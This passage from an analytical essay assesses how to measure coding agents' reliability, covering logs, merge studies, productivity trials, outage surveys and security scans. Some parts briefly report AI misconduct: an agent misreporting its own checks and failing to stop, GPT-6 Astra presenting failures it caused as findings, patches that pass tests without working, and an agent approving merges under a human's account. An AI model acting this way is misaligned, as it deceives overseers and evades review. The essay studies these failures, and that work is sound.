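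Adaptive thinking is probably the best explanation for the first fall, given its timing and Cherny's admission. But the new model arrived at the same time, and the team's work was also changing. The team had merged 191,000 lines in one weekend during the good period, and one commenter suggested that the agents were now struggling with a messy codebase they had written themselves. The logs contain no test that could distinguish between these explanations.

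The logs record which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, in order. Only some of this is relevant to the quality of its work. An agent that searches better might read fewer files and make equally good changes, so a falling ratio of reads to edits is a reason to inspect the changes. To show that an update caused a decline, a team would have to rerun some of the January tasks on both the old and new versions. Several developers in the Hacker News thread saw no decline, including some who made the agent research and plan before editing.

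A harness automatically records each tool call and its output, but many teams also ask the agent to keep its own progress notes, which can be wrong. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a Claude Code set-up in which one agent checked for changes to files outside the plan, recorded the result, and was supposed to stop work if it found any. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in only four of those cases. It also recorded some unplanned changes as clean. Teams should therefore check an agent's notes against the files.

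Anyone who wants to repeat Laurenzo's analysis needs to save the logs first. According to noxa, Claude Code deletes them after 20 days by default, but users can raise the limit in the settings.

### Signals from everyday work

Teams can also track changes in how developers treat the agent's output. These signals are easy to collect and cover real work, but each can change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

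**Reverts.** A reverted change is strong evidence that something went wrong, but it often comes late. A bug that surfaces after six weeks may come from an agent version the team no longer uses. Teams also often fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, so the revert count misses those failures. An agent that produces twice as many changes at the same quality will cause twice as many reverts, so teams should count reverts per merged change.

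**Corrections.** Developers may send an agent more corrections because its work has gotten worse or because they have given it harder tasks. In Laurenzo's logs, "simplest" became more than seven times as frequent in developers' prompts, and "please" about half as frequent. A Hacker News user found 2.1 times as many expletives per message in their own logs from the latest week as in those from the three weeks before, and commented that either the model or their patience had degraded. Corrections can also fall because developers have stopped reading the agent's work closely.

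A rising share of accepted changes may reflect better code or weaker review. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a fintech startup that required someone other than a change's author to approve it. In 71 of 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from an agent using the tech lead's account, so the changes looked like accepted work although no person had approved them.

**Cost per accepted change.** Total cost divided by the number of accepted changes is a fairer basis for comparing agents than the price of a run. Suppose one agent costs $2 per run and developers accept half of its changes, while another costs $3 and they accept 80%. The first costs $4 per accepted change and the second $3.75. If reviewing each run also takes half an hour of a developer's time, worth $50, the figures become $104 and $66, so leaving out review time hides most of the difference. Cost per accepted change also falls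 when developers split work into smaller changes or approve changes more readily, even though the agent is no better.

Changes in usage can distort costs even more. Laurenzo's team sent roughly the same number of prompts in February and March, but its estimated computing cost rose from $345 to more than $42,000, partly because the team had deliberately started running many more sessions at once. Laurenzo estimated that the agent's poorer work had multiplied requests another 8 to 16 times, but this depends on how many requests the extra sessions would have sent anyway.

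Combining several signals into one score makes them harder to interpret. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, based on defects, security issues and task completion rates. Without the separate figures and the number of tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the agent finished less work, wrote less secure code or both.

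None of these signals measures $e$, the share of failures that the developer's check misses, which had a large effect on the estimate in hours. A team can estimate $e$ by picking ten accepted changes at random each week and giving them a second, thorough review. After three months it would have reviewed about 130 changes. If 13 of them were faulty, the share of accepted changes with a missed fault would be about 10%, give or take 5 points. The team multiplies that share by the number of changes accepted over the three months to estimate the number of missed failures. It then divides that number by the sum of the missed failures and the failures that the first check caught in the same period.

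## What happens to merged code, production systems and developers' time

An agent's value depends on what happens after a scoring program or reviewer has judged its work in a team's own test suite, including whether a maintainer merges the change, whether it breaks something for customers, and how many hours the whole job took. Fewer studies measure these outcomes, and most of those studies tested models that developers have since replaced.

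### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 patches written by five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet of 2025. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, three of the projects behind the benchmark. They didn't know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

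Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 original human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's merge rate by that figure, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%.

The average merge rate was 24 points below the average test pass rate after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. Judging from these gaps, the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but wrote a patch the maintainers would merge on only about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly four in ten of the model patches that passed, compared with about seven in ten of the human ones.

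The 68% figure is based on only 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%, so the conclusion would still hold.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 did, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus hardly raised the share of mergeable patches, though many more of its failures were working code that was badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. A badly written patch takes up the project's time later, but a patch that passes the tests without working is more dangerous for a team that merges whatever passes, because no later step would catch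 it.

METR gave each agent a single attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor would. It therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. But METR also made the test easier by removing leftover debugging files from the patches and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

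The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) were seriously flawed, because with a sample of 27 tasks, the true share of tasks whose tests reject valid patches could be as high as 19%.

METR also found that merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This difference mostly disappears when the analysis covers only models that were the best available at their release, so I would not use it for forecasting.

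For newer models, the closest evidence comes from Cognition's FrontierCode, which includes maintainers' conditions in its scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on a wider set of 150, according to AI Beat (2026). In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks, according to Anthropic's figures in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. In Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark, an acceptable patch earns between 70% and 100%. Under that rule, an average of 51.8% could mean that 52% to 74% of the patches were acceptable, so AI Beat's interpretation of the score as failure on about half of the wider set may be too pessimistic.

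### Pull requests that people chose to submit

Studies of real pull requests on GitHub report much higher acceptance. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of human pull requests. They merged about 46% of the Claude Code pull requests without further changes, which is 54.9% of those accepted.

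The 83.8% figure probably differs from METR's mainly because it reflects the work of a developer as well as the agent, while METR measured a single unedited attempt. The developer chose a suitable task, could discard a bad attempt before anyone saw it, and could revise the change after a comment.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers a much larger collection of 456,000 pull requests by five agents across 61,000 repositories. Maintainers accepted the agents' pull requests less often than people's, and the agents' changes were structurally simpler. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years. When developers can submit changes that quickly, the number merged is a poor measure of useful work.

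An acceptance rate also doesn't measure what happens to code after it is merged. To find out whether the code lasted, a researcher has to follow each change for months and work out which later commits repaired it. Comparing agent and human code is difficult too, because people may well give agents the simpler tasks. If agent-written changes need fewer repairs, the easier tasks could be the reason.

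### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models' output by the standard it applies to its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models each received 11 tasks in five areas, including building interactive data tools and designing graphics. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt without human help.

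In November Epoch published results for six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

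The percentage is the share of items on a grading list that the output satisfied, so 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work is finished, because the missing items may be the hard ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The report would have misled anyone who trusted it, and fixing it would have meant repeating the experiment.

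Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it, but their choice of tasks made that result more likely. They removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A benchmark that drops each task once models can do it will contain only tasks that models fail.

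The results also don't apply directly to programmers, because most of the tasks involve research or design. The leading models did best on the well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. The November finding most relevant to coding agents is probably that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, so developers have little reason to rely on an agent to check its own changes.

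AI agents' scores on paid work can rise quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI output matches a paid professional's on real freelance projects. The rate was 15.8% for Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The projects include architecture, video and 3D design as well as web apps, so the percentages themselves are little guide to software work.

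### Developers' estimates of the time they save

The best-known measurement of how AI affects developers' time is METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

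The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken about 19% longer with it.

One reason for such errors is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer compares the time with AI to an imagined time without it. Another is that effort is easy to confuse with time. Reading a message while the agent works feels like a break, but those minutes still count toward the task, as do the minutes spent working out what the agent did. Developers may also remember an agent finishing a day's work in ten minutes more clearly than they remember making many small corrections. The trial measured the gap between perceived and actual time but couldn't determine how much each reason contributed.

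The slowdown in the trial surprised METR partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. METR now finds it slightly less surprising, because maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

The 19% figure is out of date. It comes from a trial of models that are almost two years old, with developers who knew their code unusually well, many of whom had little experience with Cursor. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and described its problems in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable,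 but thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

The main problem was that developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them by hand. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves 60% of the time on three of them and nothing on the others, the true saving is 18%. If the developer keeps those three out, the trial will measure a saving of zero.

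Running several agents at once also makes it harder to time each task. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and all three finish, each task took an hour by the clock but an average of only 20 minutes of the developer's time. A trial that times single tasks would have to choose one of these figures or rely again on self-estimates, by asking the developer to divide up the hour from memory.

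Developers who use AI to work faster can also end up understanding less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and a random half could use an AI assistant. That half finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant was a chat tool, not an agent. Agents leave developers even less code to write, so I expect their effect on understanding to be at least as large, but the trial didn't test that.

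### What a survey about outages can show

In October 2026, two trade publications covered the same survey of AI and production failures. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran it for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells tools for finding the cause of bugs, so it benefits if companies believe that AI adds hard-to-find bugs to their systems.

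*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a July and August survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American or British companies with complex codebases and software that must not fail. In the previous six months, 81% had seen a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools. More than nine in ten reported serious defects, poorly optimized code or bugs that had slipped past the tests into production.

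The headline says that AI code causes outages, but the 81% can't show that agents write worse code than people. If agents write a share $s$ of a company's code, and that code causes incidents exactly as often as human code does, the chance that at least one of $k$ incidents involves agent-written code is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

In the JetBrains survey, developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their code. With that share and three incidents in six months, the formula gives 85%. An answer of 81% is therefore consistent with agent-written code being no worse than human code. It is also consistent with agent-written code being much worse, if the companies had fewer incidents. To distinguish these cases, the survey would need the number of incidents before each company adopted agents, or the number per thousand agent-written and human-written changes.

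"Linked to" is also a judgement, and Undo's respondents were managers, who may know an incident only from a summary. A team that has just adopted agents will probably look for an agent's mistake first. Of the respondents, 93% also said that an AI hallucination had led somebody to misdiagnose the root cause of a problem. Such misdiagnoses could link agents to incidents they didn't cause, or miss incidents they did cause.

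The survey's figures on time are leaders' estimates, which may be as unreliable as the developers' estimates in METR's trial. The leaders estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code. Without figures from before AI, we can't tell whether that is an improvement. If engineers used to spend 17 hours debugging and 20 writing code, agents have halved the time spent writing code and left debugging time unchanged. Stokel-Walker attributes the long debugging hours largely to the 35% of AI-generated code that reaches production before the team fully understands it. The survey didn't test that explanation, and the 35% is also a manager's guess at what other people understand.

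Most of the leaders (79%) said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. I find this answer the most informative because managers usually know how often their company releases software, so it depends less on opinion than the other answers do. Undo's chief technology officer, Mark Williamson, says that AI has helped the early part of the pipeline a lot and "the output end of the pipeline, not so much". But release frequency can miss an increase in output, because a company may release on a fixed schedule, such as every two weeks, and put twice as much into each release.

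*AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reported in November on another survey, sponsored by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The survey found that enterprises were letting agents change both code and production systems without being able to trace what the agents did or stop them quickly. The sponsor sells products for this problem, but a company can check whether it logs its agents' actions and can cut off their access, whereas asking a manager rarely establishes what caused an outage. The result also matches what happened at PocketOS, where an agent's deletion request went through without any check.

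### Counting security flaws

A vendor can also examine agent-written code directly, which avoids relying on developers' memories and opinions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by DryRun Security, which sells an automated security reviewer. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Gemini with 2.5 Pro each worked on two applications, a web app for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game. The instructions read like ordinary product specifications and didn't mention security. DryRun's reviewer found 143 issues, and 26 of the 30 pull requests had at least one.

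The table gives the number of issues in a scan of the whole codebase before the agents started and after they had finished.

| Application | Before | Claude Code | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Allergy tracker | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

The three copies of the allergy tracker started with 27 issues in total and had 53 in the final scans, so the agents' work added a net 26, far fewer than the 143 in the headline. Part of the difference could come from flaws that the agents later removed, repeated counting over 38 scans, or DryRun's different methods for single changes and whole codebases. The net figure is more useful to a team that wants to know what state its application will end up in.

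The game's multiplayer mode had one of the most instructive flaws:

1. The agent wrote a login check and attached it to the game's ordinary web requests.
2. Multiplayer games used a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that players can exchange data continuously. A separate piece of code opens it.
3. The agent didn't attach the login check to that code, so anyone could connect without logging in.

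All three agents made this mistake. A test in which a logged-in player joins a game would pass, because the missing check only matters when someone without an account tries to join. Agents also wrote code to limit how many requests a user can send but never connected it to the application, so a reviewer who searched the code for a rate limiter would have found one that was not in use.

DryRun sells the tool that counted the 143 issues. It says the tool found 88% of planted vulnerabilities in an earlier test, but that rate doesn't show how many of the 143 were false alarms. DryRun also had no human developers build the same applications, so the test can't show that agents are less secure than people, who forget rate limits too. The models tested are also at least a generation behind the current ones. The test does show which flaws to look for when a specification leaves out security, and a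 team could list them in its standing instructions.

### What heavy professional use shows

Professionals who know about these problems still use agents for most of their work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Some people outside the companies that sell the models are enthusiastic too. Before GPT-6 Astra launched, the newsletter Latent Space tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, used more than 20 billion tokens, and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

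I see no reason to doubt the figure. Anthropic has an interest in a high one, but a false statement in a securities filing carries legal risks. It is less clear what the figure shows about reliability, because a share of contributions counts only merged code, after engineers had directed the agent, rejected some attempts and asked for changes to others. The figure would be the same whether Claude had needed one attempt per change or five.

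With the earlier illustrative values and 10 hours of damage from a missed failure, the expected gain from using an agent and checking its work is $4.9p - 2.4$ hours per task, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The gain is positive when $p$ is above 49%, so an agent that fails on half of all tasks is worth using as long as somebody checks the work. Without checking, the agent would need to succeed 77% of the time. If a missed failure caused 100 hours of damage, the agent would need to succeed 82% of the time even with checking.

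Heavy use under review is therefore good evidence that agents are useful, but weak evidence of how often they fail. Use without review would be stronger evidence of reliability, at least from teams that would notice the damage. At Anthropic, complete human review must be getting difficult. If an engineer there went from contributing 100 lines a day in 2024 to 4,500 now, reading a day's code at 400 lines an hour would take more than 11 hours. Part of the checking has almost certainly moved to automated tests and other agents.

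That arrangement has also failed publicly, when it let through the Claude Code bug that discarded the model's reasoning. This was one bug among a very large number of changes, and without knowing how many, we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's code has become more or less reliable since agents began writing it.

### The case for tests

Many developers who rely on agents say that the quality of a project's tests matters more than the choice of model. Willison made this argument in a 2025 essay, *Vibe engineering*, writing that a coding agent can work very fast with a thorough and stable test suite, but without one may report that something works when it hasn't tried it.

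Tests help because an agent can run them as it works, as in the auth.ts job, and keep editing until they pass. A good suite raises the success rate and makes the remaining failures more visible to the developer. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks without tests, and a test suite catches 70% of its failures, half of which the agent repairs. The success rate rises to 87%. Another 7% of tasks end with a failing test that the developer can see, and the other 6% fail but look like successes. If the developer's own check misses a tenth of the failures that look like successes, and each missed failure leads to 100 hours of lost time, the result goes from a loss of 0.3 hours per task to a gain of 1.4 hours. This assumes that the agent reports the failing tests and doesn't weaken them.

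*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how sixteen agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. Carlini didn't supervise each step. He put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents, because an unsupervised agent will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one.

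A compiler is an unusually good subject for this because programmers have spent decades writing tests for C compilers, and an existing compiler, GCC, can supply the right answer for any program. A company that wants a new booking page has no such tests or reference program. If the agent misreads the request and writes both the code and the tests, the tests will repeat the mistake and pass. Mehta's experiment supports this, since asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first didn't raise its success rate. A test is a much better check if it comes from another source, such as a colleague, the old version of the system or a customer's bug report.

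METR's maintainers also rejected many patches that had passed tests written by people. Tests can catch some of the problems they found, such as broken behaviour elsewhere in the project, but few projects test for code that is long-winded or ignores local conventions. DryRun's open WebSocket shows a similar limit, because a test suite that only covers what legitimate users do won't detect access that should have been blocked.

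Even Carlini's compiler was good mainly at what the tests measured. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites, but the programs it produced with every optimization turned on were less efficient than GCC's with every optimization turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before.
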